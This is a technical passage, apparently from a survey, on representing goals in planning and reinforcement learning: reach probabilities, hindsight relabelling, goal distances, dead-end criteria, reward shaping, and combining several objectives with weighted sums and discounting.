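Loops matter in practice because they affect when a planner can safely stop iterating. Programs that verify probabilistic systems usually stopped when two successive rounds barely differed, and Brázdil and colleagues report that until about a decade ago the popular ones could stop far from the true value. A safer method also computes an upper bound, starting from 1 and working down, and stops when the upper and lower bounds are close. In the grid, the upper bound for cells 1 and 4 would stay at 1 forever. Merging them into one cell, whose only exits lead to cells 2 and 5, lets the upper bound fall to 0.9.

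Even the correct κ doesn't fully determine what to do. In cell 4, moving to cell 5 and moving to cell 1 both have a value of 0.9, and a robot that breaks the tie badly never arrives. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, choose the action with the shortest expected time to success from among those with the highest κ. They also build avoidance into the equation:

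κ(x) = max_a [f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)].

For state x and action a, f_g is the probability that the goal is met, and f_c is the probability that no constraint is broken. The first term covers success now, and the second covers continuing safely and succeeding later.

### Learning to reach any goal

These calculations require known transition probabilities and a single fixed region. When a robot arm has to push a box to wherever its user points, the transition probabilities are unknown and each target position defines a new region. Such tasks usually use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the desired goal as an extra input. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced the corresponding value function, in which one neural network estimates Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Because all goals share the network, experience with one goal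 can improve the estimates for others.

Goals of this kind are hard to learn because success is rare at first. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a test that each state passes or fails, such as whether a box is within a certain distance of the target. The agent receives −1 for every step on which the test fails, so every run looks equally bad until the agent first succeeds by accident. The paper's simplest example is a row of n bits that the agent flips one at a time to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and random flipping will practically never produce the right one.

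"Hindsight Experience Replay" proposed relabelling failed runs. After each run, the agent stores every step with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the run did achieve, such as its final state, and recalculates the rewards. This is valid because the goal influenced which actions the agent chose but not what those actions did. If the agent aimed for cell 3 but ended in cell 5, the run is still an example of how to reach cell 5. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. A standard algorithm solved the bit-flipping task with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling.

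On simulated robot-arm tasks, relabelling also worked better with a reward based only on success or failure than with rewards shaped to guide the arm. A target region can therefore be easier to learn from than a graded score, even though it carries less information.

Contrastive learning is a newer way to use achieved states as goals. The network learns to distinguish states that came later in the same run from states in other runs, and its score for a goal reflects how likely the agent is to get there. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), evaluating short sequences of actions instead of single actions improved this method by an average of 32% across 21 environments from OGBench, a benchmark built for learning to reach goals from recorded data. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard tasks of the older D4RL benchmark as saturated since 2024, so OGBench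 is a more informative test.

Learning from achieved states is biased toward easy goals, because an agent achieves them far more often than hard ones. *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) counters this bias by giving extra weight to states near the end of a run, which usually take more steps to reach. In tests on a real three-fingered robot hand that had to turn a valve to any requested angle, the method succeeded about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times the rate of the earlier contrastive method.

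### Distances to a goal

If every action has a certain outcome, learning to reach goals amounts to learning distances. Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from s to g. An agent that receives a single reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ per step, then has an optimal value of γ^d(s, g). These distances obey the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

because going to w first is one way of getting to g. They need not be symmetric. A robot can get from cell 2 to the stairwell in one step, but it can never get back, so the distance in that direction is infinite.

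An agent can use the triangle inequality to estimate a long distance from two short ones, even if no recorded run covers the whole route. The simplest method is to try many intermediate points w and keep the one with the shortest estimated total. However, this often selects a point whose distance the network has underestimated, and repeating the calculation compounds the error.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, avoid this choice. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly halves a stretch of a recorded run until it reaches single steps, whose length it knows. It learns the short pieces first, then combines them into longer ones. A stretch of 1,024 steps needs 10 levels of combination, whereas working back one step at a time needs about a thousand. A second training objective connects pieces of different runs to find shortcuts. The table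 gives success rates on the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench. SHARSA, the best earlier method, picks subgoals along the way. TRL, a close relative of DCRL, splits runs at random points and learns the pieces in no particular order.

| Task | DCRL | SHARSA | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 93% | 42% | 79% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 87% | 55% | 51% |
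| Moving four cubes | 37% | 74% | 0% |
| Moving eight cubes | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Average | 64% | 55% | 45% |

When Jeon and Lee trained the long pieces before the short ones, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. Distance can't be the only difficulty, since SHARSA is better at moving cubes, which takes fewer steps than the maze. On CALVIN, a benchmark of robot manipulation, DCRL completed four subtasks in a row in only 8% of attempts, and the best competitor did so in 3%.

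A planner that uses a symmetric distance can send an agent through a waypoint that the agent can leave but not enter. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (Boock, Akgül and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by learning directed distances. The paper compares planning with and without direction, using a simulated four-legged robot. Including direction raised the average score from 62.5 to 79.0 and from 65.2 to 73.8 in the two largest mazes, but made almost no difference in a smaller maze or on a kitchen task.

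Distances become misleading when actions can fail. On the slippery grid, cell 1 is two steps from the goal across the ice and four through the puddle. A method that assumes deterministic outcomes would treat a successful crossing of the ice as proof of a two-step route and choose it, although the longer route is safer. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that DCRL relies on this assumption. The average number of steps cannot rank the policies from cell 1 either, because it is infinite whenever there is some chance of never arriving, and every policy has at least a 10% chance of that. The probability of reaching the goal still distinguishes a good policy from a bad one here.

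### Regions of experience

A region can contain distributions over experiences instead of states of the world, as Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) propose in *States as goal-directed concepts*. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy in a given environment produces each possible experience with some probability. Like Bowling and colleagues, Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference, here between these distributions. All the distributions that the agent finds equally good form a telic state, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

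*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates this with a walk to the park. If only arrival matters, all routes belong to the same telic state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. The goal therefore determines which differences between routes matter, whereas in ordinary planning somebody chooses the states first and then marks some of them as the goal.

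To learn, the agent needs to know how far its policy is from the telic state it wants. Amir and colleagues measure this telic distance as

R = min D(P ‖ P_π),

where P_π is the distribution the policy produces, P ranges over the distributions in the telic state, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A theorem from probability theory gives R a concrete meaning: the chance that N runs of the policy happen to look like a member of the telic state shrinks roughly as e^(−NR). The agent adjusts its policy to make R smaller.

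Suppose the owner of the grid robot considers any policy acceptable if at least 90% of its runs reach cell 3, and has no other preferences. This gives two telic states, acceptable and unacceptable. From cell 1, the route through the puddle is acceptable. The route over the ice succeeds 80% of the time, and its telic distance from the acceptable set is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037. The chance that 100 runs over the ice include at least 90 successes is therefore at most about 2.5%.

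This kind of region can express the 4% limit on falls because it consists of distributions over runs. However, telic states are less convenient for planning. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that grouping experiences by the goal discards information and that the resulting states may not have the Markov property, on which the Bellman equation depends. Their evidence so far is also limited. They worked through a choice between two levers and fitted goals to the behaviour of rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. They plot reaction times for only one rat, and these varied with the telic state but not consistently with the number of trials.

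### What a bare region leaves out

Reach probability does not account for cost, as the delivery robot's two dry policies showed. Classical planners give each action a cost and search for the plan that enters the region at the lowest total cost. Under Ringstrom and Schrater's rule, time matters only when choosing among policies that are equally likely to succeed, so the smallest gain in probability justifies any delay, which suits a rescue robot better than one that delivers coffee.

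When a goal is a region of states, partial success counts as failure, even if a box stops just outside the permitted distance from its target. Widening that distance would make this result a success, but the robot would then have no reason to aim for the middle.

Requirements on how the agent reaches the target states are harder to add. Brázdil and colleagues mention a robot that should reach a research site while saving power and avoiding dangerous terrain. The terrain can be specified as a second region, which the robot must avoid, but other requirements concern the whole route. Nakamura and colleagues made two of their robot tasks harder by adding such requirements. One required the arm to push a box along the shortest path, and the other restricted the height of a box while the arm carried it. Neither requirement can be checked from the box's final position.

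## Translating one form into the other

A goal region can be converted into a policy value by scoring each run 1 if it enters the region and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is then its average score, which is the probability that it reaches the region. PPDDL, a language for describing planning problems with uncertain actions, includes this conversion. Younes's *Plan Objectives* explains that the PPDDL variable goal-achieved equals 1 if a run ends in a goal state, so its expected value is the probability of success.

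The score can also come from a reward on single steps. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) describes a reward of 1 for a step into the region and 0 for every other step, without discounting. The region must be absorbing, meaning the robot stays there once it arrives. Otherwise it could step out and back in to collect the reward twice.

Haddawy and Hanks found that the policy more likely to reach the goal is guaranteed to score higher only if every successful run gets the same score and every failed run gets the same lower score. If some successes are worth more than others, a policy can succeed more often and still be worth less.

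### Three rewards for one region

Designers also use two other rewards for the same region. One gives 1 on entry, with a discount, and the other gives −1 for every step until entry. Suppose a robot has a safe route that succeeds with probability 0.95 and takes 20 steps, and a risky route that succeeds with probability 0.80 and takes 5. On either route, a failure happens at the last step and leaves the robot permanently at the bottom of a stairwell.

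| Reward | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on entry, no discount | 0.95 | 0.80 | Safe |
| 1 on entry, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.34 | 0.80 × 0.95⁵ = 0.62 | Risky |
| −1 per step, no discount | −∞ | −∞ | Neither |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.95 | −13.2 | −7.6 | Risky |

Here the entry reward is multiplied by γ once for each step taken. The two routes tie when 0.80γ⁵ = 0.95γ²⁰, which gives γ¹⁵ = 0.842 and γ ≈ 0.989. Setting γ to 0.99 therefore produces the safe route and setting it to 0.98 produces the risky one, even if the designer had no view about risk.

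The discounted values are correct reach probabilities for a different robot that also has a 5% chance of breaking down at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, interpret discounting as optimism in the face of uncertainty. With γ = 0.95, arriving after exactly 20 steps is worth 0.36. An even chance of arriving after 5 steps or after 35 has the same average arrival time but is worth 0.47, because arriving 15 steps earlier adds more value than arriving 15 steps later removes. Never arriving is the extreme case of arriving late and is worth 0, so discounting can also favour a plan that risks never arriving.

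With a penalty of 1 per step and no discount, a robot stuck in the stairwell loses 1 per step forever, and even a 5% chance of that makes the expected loss infinite. A discount of γ = 0.95 limits the loss to 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and a run that arrives after T steps has a total of −20 + 20γᵀ. This is the discounted entry reward, γᵀ, multiplied by 20 and lowered by 20, so the two discounted rewards always rank policies the same way.

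The infinite cost is useful if some route is certain to succeed. Koenig and Liu show that the undiscounted step penalty then always selects a plan that reaches the goal, while neither discounted reward guarantees this. For example, a third route that always succeeds but takes 60 steps would have an undiscounted cost of 60, while the other two have infinite cost. With γ = 0.95, its entry reward would be worth only 0.05, so it would rank last.

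Ending the run when the robot falls would avoid the infinity, but it would also make falling the best choice for a robot that starts beside the stairwell. A fall on the first step would give a total penalty of 1, compared with 5 for the quickest arrival.

### When no route is certain

Planning researchers call a task with an undiscounted step penalty a stochastic shortest path problem. The agent must reach the goal with the lowest expected total penalty. The standard version assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two criteria for problems where this assumption may not hold.

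One approach is to assign a finite penalty D to failure. For example, a music fan with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city can hire a business jet or take a cheap flight with a tight connection. Missing the connection would waste only the price of the concert ticket, so the cheap flight may be the better choice. For the robot, the safe route has an expected cost of 20 + 0.05D and the risky one 5 + 0.20D. These are equal at D = 100, so the robot should take the safe route only if D is above 100. If D is below 6.25, it should accept the penalty and not set out.

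Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up in order to avoid a paradox. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end, which costs D. The state's expected cost is D + ε, so it is higher than a dead end's even though the agent can still reach the goal. Raising D would not help. If the agent can stop in any state at a cost of D, no state has an expected cost above D. Every state also has a guaranteed way to finish, so the standard algorithms work again.

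The other criterion is for problems where no finite penalty can be set for failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Everest, where climbers may die whatever they do. Their criterion first maximises the probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that tie, it selects the one with the lowest expected cost, counting only the runs that succeed. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same criterion in the same year, and Ringstrom and Schrater's preference for the fastest of the most reliable policies is a case of it. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also puts probability first, but includes the cost of failed runs.

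To count only successful runs, the planner changes the transition probabilities. If κ is the highest reach probability, it replaces P(s′ | s, a) with

P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) / κ(s),

which is the chance of moving to s′ given that the run will eventually succeed. On the icy cell of the six-cell grid, where κ is 0.8, the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 × 1/0.8 = 0.75 for reaching the goal and 0.25 × 0.8/0.8 = 0.25 for staying in place. The stairwell has dropped out, and a successful run needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 attempts on average.

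Kolobov and colleagues prove that a high enough penalty D for failure selects the same policies as putting the probability of reaching the goal first. They know of no principled way to find that penalty in advance, but 500 was enough on all 21 benchmark problems they tested, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than the two-stage calculation. If the penalty is too low, policies that differ greatly in reliability can have the same expected cost. In one example, an action that costs 3 always reaches the goal, while an action that costs 1 succeeds half the time. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3.

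A low penalty D for failure can even favour a route that succeeds less often and costs more when it does succeed. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) gives an example in which one route always succeeds at a cost of 20. Another succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With D = 10, the unreliable route has an expected cost of only 19, because it fails early. Roche and colleagues instead ask the user for the lowest acceptable reach probability, and then minimise the average cost of successful runs. If the earlier robot with two routes must succeed at least 85% of the time, it should choose between them at random, taking the safe route with probability one third. Its successful runs then take 10.6 steps on average.

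*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) uses a score that rewards both success and low cost. In its exponential version, a run that reaches the goal at cost C earns K + γᶜ, and a run that never reaches it earns 0. The value of a policy is therefore K times its reach probability plus its discounted entry reward. With γ = 0.95, the risky route is better if K is below 1.86, and the safe route is better if K is above 1.86.

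Under this score, the best choice also depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated. With K = 1.5, a robot that has just started should take the risky route, but one that has already used five steps should take the safe route, because less of the bonus for speed remains. The state therefore has to include the accumulated cost.

### From a total reward to a region

A designer can also turn a reward into a goal region by recording the total reward so far in each state and choosing a threshold c. The region contains every extended state in which the run has ended with a total of at least c. The probability of reaching this region is the probability of earning at least c.

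The extended state space is larger but can still be manageable. For whole-number costs and a fixed budget B, Roche and colleagues' construction has at most n(B + 1) + 2 states, where n is the number of ordinary states in which success is still undecided. The delivery robot has 70 such states, so a budget of 20 steps gives at most 1,472 extended states. If the total is discounted, each extended state must also include the step number.

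A single threshold does not always preserve the ranking of options by expected reward, because it ignores how far a reward falls above or below it. In Skalse and Abate's example, the choice is between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Expected reward favours the gamble, at 5.5. A threshold of 5 favours the certain reward, which always meets it, while the gamble meets it half the time. Raising the threshold to 6 favours the gamble again, because the certain reward never meets it.

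An exact translation has to use all the thresholds. If the total R is a whole number from 0 to N, then

E[R] = P(R ≥ 1) + P(R ≥ 2) + … + P(R ≥ N).

Suppose we draw c at random from 1 to N after the run and count the run as a success if R is at least c. The probability of success is E[R]/N, which ranks policies exactly as expected reward does. In the example, N is 11, and the two options succeed with probabilities 5/11 and 5.5/11. Any bounded total can become a reach probability in a similar way, but the designer still has to specify every reward, so the resulting region lacks the brevity that makes regions attractive.

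### A path with a detour

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares the two forms in worlds where the outcome of every action is certain, as groundwork for a user study. A goal is a list of facts, and the optimal plans are the shortest ones that make all of them true. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a fact and an action. The reward for taking an action in a state is the sum of that action's numbers over the facts that hold there. An extra action, exit, ends the run.

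Proposition 1 in the paper is that every path the robot can follow without repeating a state is optimal under some reward, even if no goal makes it optimal. For example, in the six-cell grid with a dry floor, the robot could go from cell 1 to 4, 5, 2 and then 3. Cells 1 and 2 are neighbours, so it could have skipped 4 and 5. The direct path makes whatever facts hold in cell 3 true sooner, so no goal makes the detour optimal. To show that some reward does, Rani and colleagues set every reward to 0. All policies then tie, so the detour and exiting at once are both optimal.

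This is weak evidence that rewards are more expressive. Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified if it permits paths other than the intended one, and the all-zero reward permits every path. The comparison is also uneven, because their definition of an optimal plan penalises extra steps and the all-zero reward doesn't. If every plan that reached the goal counted as a solution, the detour would solve "the robot is in cell 3".

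A better argument for this grid uses a reward that subtracts 1 for any action that departs from the detour, including an early exit. Following the detour is then the only way to avoid a penalty, whereas a set of cells can't require the detour. But this reward amounts to a list of the correct moves, and a target set could also require them if the state recorded which cells the robot had visited. The two-room task needed the same kind of memory before either form could express it.

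Proposition 2 translates a goal into a reward. The agent earns a positive amount r for each goal fact that is true when it exits, and 0 for everything else. Rani and colleagues argue that the agent can earn this reward only if the goal holds, and that discounting encourages it to reach the goal sooner. This is correct for a goal with one fact, but if the goal has two, an agent that exits when only one is true still earns r, half the full amount.

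Suppose the delivery robot's hallway is dry, so it can deliver the coffee in four actions, or both the coffee and the mail in seven. Exiting after the coffee is worth rγ⁴, and exiting after both is worth 2rγ⁷. If γ is below 0.79, the robot should leave without delivering the mail. The translation works if the designer gives the reward only when all the goal facts are true, but this requires defining the reward on whole states instead of single facts.

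### Goals as summaries of preferences

In these conversions, the region represents everything its owner cares about. Two older approaches start from the owner's preferences and treat a goal as information about them.

Wellman and Doyle take a goal to be something preferable when all else is equal. To define "all else", they describe each outcome by whether the proposed goal holds and by a list of its other attributes. For every fixed setting of those attributes, the outcome where the goal holds must be preferred to the one where it doesn't.

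Whether something counts as a goal can depend on the choice of attributes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, somebody likes to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference changes with the situation. Suppose the other attributes include "out of the rain with a coat" and "out of the rain without a coat". Putting on a coat indoors changes both of these, so when the other attributes are held fixed, only the comparisons in the rain remain, and wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for a more fundamental goal, such as staying dry.

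Having several goals still leaves most choices open. One outcome is better than another only if it meets every goal the other meets, plus at least one more, and is otherwise the same. Coffee without mail and mail without coffee are therefore not comparable. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations of success and failure, and only 11% of the pairs can be ranked by this rule.

Planners also commonly break a goal into parts, but Wellman and Doyle prove that this isn't always valid. For example, a town may want the old bridge closed and the new one open, but see no benefit in closing the old bridge alone.

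Haddawy and Hanks fill in the missing comparisons with numbers. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of a run is

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₙUₙ + k_rU_r,

where each U₁ to Uₙ measures how well the run meets one goal, U_r covers resources such as fuel and money, and the weights k set their relative importance. This requires the value of meeting one goal not to depend on the others. "Have the truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m." must therefore be a single goal, since an empty truck with a full tank is of little use.

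Each goal can also have a time limit. In one example, a supplier can deliver up to 10 tons of tomatoes per hour. Deliveries are equally valuable from 8 a.m. to noon, then lose value steadily until midnight. On a scale where full deliveries all day are worth 1, a full delivery at noon is worth 0.1, and the same delivery at 8 p.m. is worth 0.032.

*Utility-Directed Planning* represents such goals compactly with a logical formula for what to achieve, a curve that stays at 1 until the deadline and then falls, and a number for the goal's importance. With a deadline of 20 steps, the safe route is worth 0.95 and the risky one 0.80. If the curve instead falls in a straight line from 1 at step 10 to 0 at step 30, the safe route is worth 0.475 and the risky one is better. The person who wants the job done can check whether such a curve is right, but hardly anyone could check a discount factor of 0.989.

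Keeping the goals separate also helps the planner. PYRRHUS, a planner that Haddawy and Hanks describe, calculates the most that an unfinished plan could still achieve on each goal and on resources. It combines these limits into an upper bound on the plan's utility, so it can discard a plan that cannot beat the best one so far. If it could only compare complete outcomes, it would have to finish every plan first.

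### Changing the reward without changing the goal

One region can correspond to many rewards. Potential-based shaping can convert one such reward into another by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, which keeps the same policies optimal. The two discounted rewards for the safe and risky routes differ only by this kind of shaping and by scale. If the reward for entering the region is 19, Φ is 20 outside it and 0 inside, and γ = 0.95, then shaping adds 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1 to each step that stays outside. It adds −20 to the step that enters, reducing that step's reward from 19 to −1, so every step up to and including entry carries a penalty of 1.

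Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. They traced several well-known errors in reward design to bonuses that were not potential-based. Suppose a robot on the dry grid earns 1 for entering cell 3, plus 0.2 for every step that brings it closer. With γ = 0.95 and the first step undiscounted, going straight from cell 1 to cell 3 earns 1.34, while walking back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns 2.05. A potential-based bonus would have been taken back each time the robot stepped away from the goal.

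Shaping can make learning much faster. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the estimated distance to the goal or from subgoals. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that instead adds the potential to its initial value estimates. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that changing either the rewards or the initial values could make a seemingly exponential search for a goal tractable. If every action carries a penalty, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new actions instead of wandering at random.

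*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler reward bonuses that can change the optimal policy.

The guarantee depends on a discount or on runs that end. It can fail on the icy grid when there is no discount and entering cell 3 earns a reward of 1. In this example, each cell's potential is its κ, except at the goal and in the stairwell, where the potential is 0. From cell 1, where κ is 0.9, the best policy has a shaped value of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A robot that walks between cells 1 and 4 forever also scores 0, because both cells have the same potential. Under the shaped reward, a robot that never reaches the goal therefore scores the same as one that reaches it 90% of the time.

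## Combining goals by weighing their values

Abel and Ho describe a rat with two possible goals. Goal A is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. Goal B is to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. The best path for A bends towards the blue cheese, and the best path for B bends towards the pink one. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones, whereas the best path for the combined goal reaches all three.

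Combining the rewards instead of the paths avoids this error. If the new reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and both goals have the same discount factor, then the value of every policy is the same weighted sum:

V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π).

The agent can plan for r as it would for any other reward, but it has to plan again for every new combination. Reusing the values it has already calculated for A and B would take less computation, but the equation holds for one policy at a time, and the highest values for A and B usually belong to different policies. There may be no single policy that achieves both, so their weighted sum tends to overestimate the value the agent can achieve for r.

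### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for weighted sums in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for policies. It requires the separate preferences and the combined preference to satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It also requires Pareto indifference, which means that two policies that tie on every separate goal must tie overall. The combined value must then be

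V(π) = c + w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π),

where c is a constant and the weights are the same for every state and policy.

With two goals, Pareto indifference means that the combined value of a policy depends only on the pair (V₁, V₂). Under the axioms, choosing randomly between two policies gives the average of their values, weighted by the probability of each. This holds for V₁, V₂ and the combined value. Only a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂, plus a constant, preserves these averages.

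The theorem does not determine the weights, which depend on the units of the separate values, so doubling the scale of V₁ halves w₁. A weight can even be negative. Pitis uses Pareto indifference partly to allow for a case where everyone except a sociopath is indifferent and the combined preference opposes the sociopath's. Every weight is positive if we require that a policy which is better for one goal and no worse for the others is better overall.

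Everyone must also use the same probabilities. If Sam thinks the hallway is dry and a colleague thinks it is wet, they may value the same route differently even though they want the same thing. Pitis suggests the agent could apply its own probabilities to both people's preferences.

Recent work extends the result to weaker assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions fail by at most ε, the combined utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) allows people to leave some options uncompared, so each person has a set of utility functions instead of one. Under a suitable Pareto condition, every selection of one function per person has a corresponding weighted sum.

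### On average or in every run

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example of a preference that weights seem unable to represent. The owner of some mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Suppose the three sites yield (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) tons of the two minerals. With weights w and 1 − w, the mixed site is worth 0.4 and the better of the other two is worth at least 0.5, so no weights select the mixed site.

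A defender of weights can reply that the mixed site is a poor choice, because tossing a coin between the first two sites yields (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is more of both minerals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies may choose at random, the achievable combinations of values form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Any combination that cannot be improved for one goal without a loss on another is therefore optimal for some weights.

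But it may not be the only optimum. With equal weights, the first site, the second site and every random choice between them are all worth 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* therefore favours Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, the even coin toss is the only best choice, with a shortfall of 0.5 on each mineral.

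But the coin toss still leaves one client with nothing in every run. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who may want to balance cost and comfort either on average over many trips or within each trip. These two aims require different methods. Multiplying the amounts of the two minerals gives a simple measure of balance that shows the difference between them.

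| Choice | Average yield | Value with equal weights | Product of the averages | Average product per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second site | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

An owner who judges each run by the product violates Pareto indifference. Suppose the owner compares the mixed site with a lottery that has a 40% chance of the first site, a 40% chance of the second and a 20% chance of no delivery. Each client expects 0.4 tons either way. If the clients care only about their average amounts, both are indifferent, but the owner prefers the mixed site. This preference is hard to justify if only the clients matter. It makes sense if the balance has a value of its own, for example because losing either client would close the business. The owner should then treat keeping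 both clients as a separate goal.

To maximise such a product, the agent has to store the running totals in the extended state, as a cautious agent with a square-root utility does.

Weights can be hard to set even when a weighted sum is appropriate. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output in a power station may not double the output. At the mine, raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the equipment from the second site to the first, but raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing. Hayes and colleagues argue that an engineer who sets weights in advance is guessing both what people want and how the agent will respond.

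They recommend calculating several policies and letting the user choose among the results. For linear weights, a convex coverage set is enough because it contains at least one optimal policy for every choice of weights. A mining company could prepare such a set in advance and choose from it each morning after learning the mineral prices. A Pareto coverage set includes a policy for every combination of values on the Pareto front, where no goal's value can be raised without lowering another's. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) aims to replace this collection with one policy that takes the user's preference as an extra input.

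Keeping the values separate also makes decisions easier to explain. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase and someone asks why it didn't swerve. With a single score, the robot can answer only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate values, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then question the estimated risk or the weight it was given.

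### Goals with different discount factors

A weighted sum of rewards assumes that all the goals have the same discount factor. Pitis illustrates what can happen when they differ, using an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value falls quickly the further in the future it is. Both goals have a weight of 1.

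Today, the agent values working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, it values working at 0.3 and playing at 0.5, so it plays.

Over a longer period the result is worse. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever is worth 3.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. The agent makes this plan again each day and carries out only the first step, so it plays forever.

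To avoid the reversal, the agent would have to use weights tomorrow that reflect the discounts already applied today, in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, but a Markov reward for the combined goal applies the same weights every day. Pitis proves that, for goals with arbitrary discount factors, no Markov combination can satisfy both Harsanyi's conditions and dynamic consistency, even if each goal has a Markov reward. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow to match the preferences it will have tomorrow.

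To fix this, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after every step. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play is worth 0.25, work is worth 0.27, and the agent chooses work, as it had planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each goal.

This consistency means that the agent follows the first day's preferences indefinitely, since after ten days the weight on play is only 0.3% of the weight on work. This is questionable if the agent serves successive generations of people, or people who change their minds. Pitis proposes historical discounting, in which the agent blends the updated weights with the current generation's own weights at each step. In one example, the preference gradually shifts from playing every day to playing every ten days. With a blending factor of 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then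 plays every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200.

### Limits and strict priorities

A designer who cannot choose weights for the goals may still be able to set a limit on one of them. Suppose the mine's owner wants as much of the first mineral as possible, but at least 0.4 tons of the second on average. The best policy is to choose the first site with probability 0.6 and the second site with probability 0.4, which yields an average of 0.6 tons of the first mineral and 0.4 tons of the second.

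This solution still depends on a weight. With equal weights the two sites tie, and the limit determines how to divide the runs between them. In general, a planner can search for the weight at which the best policies just meet the limit. Each trial weight gives an ordinary reward problem, and the limit then determines how to break ties. This helps explain how Abel and Ho can list constrained goals as more expressive than Markov reward but still compatible with dynamic programming.

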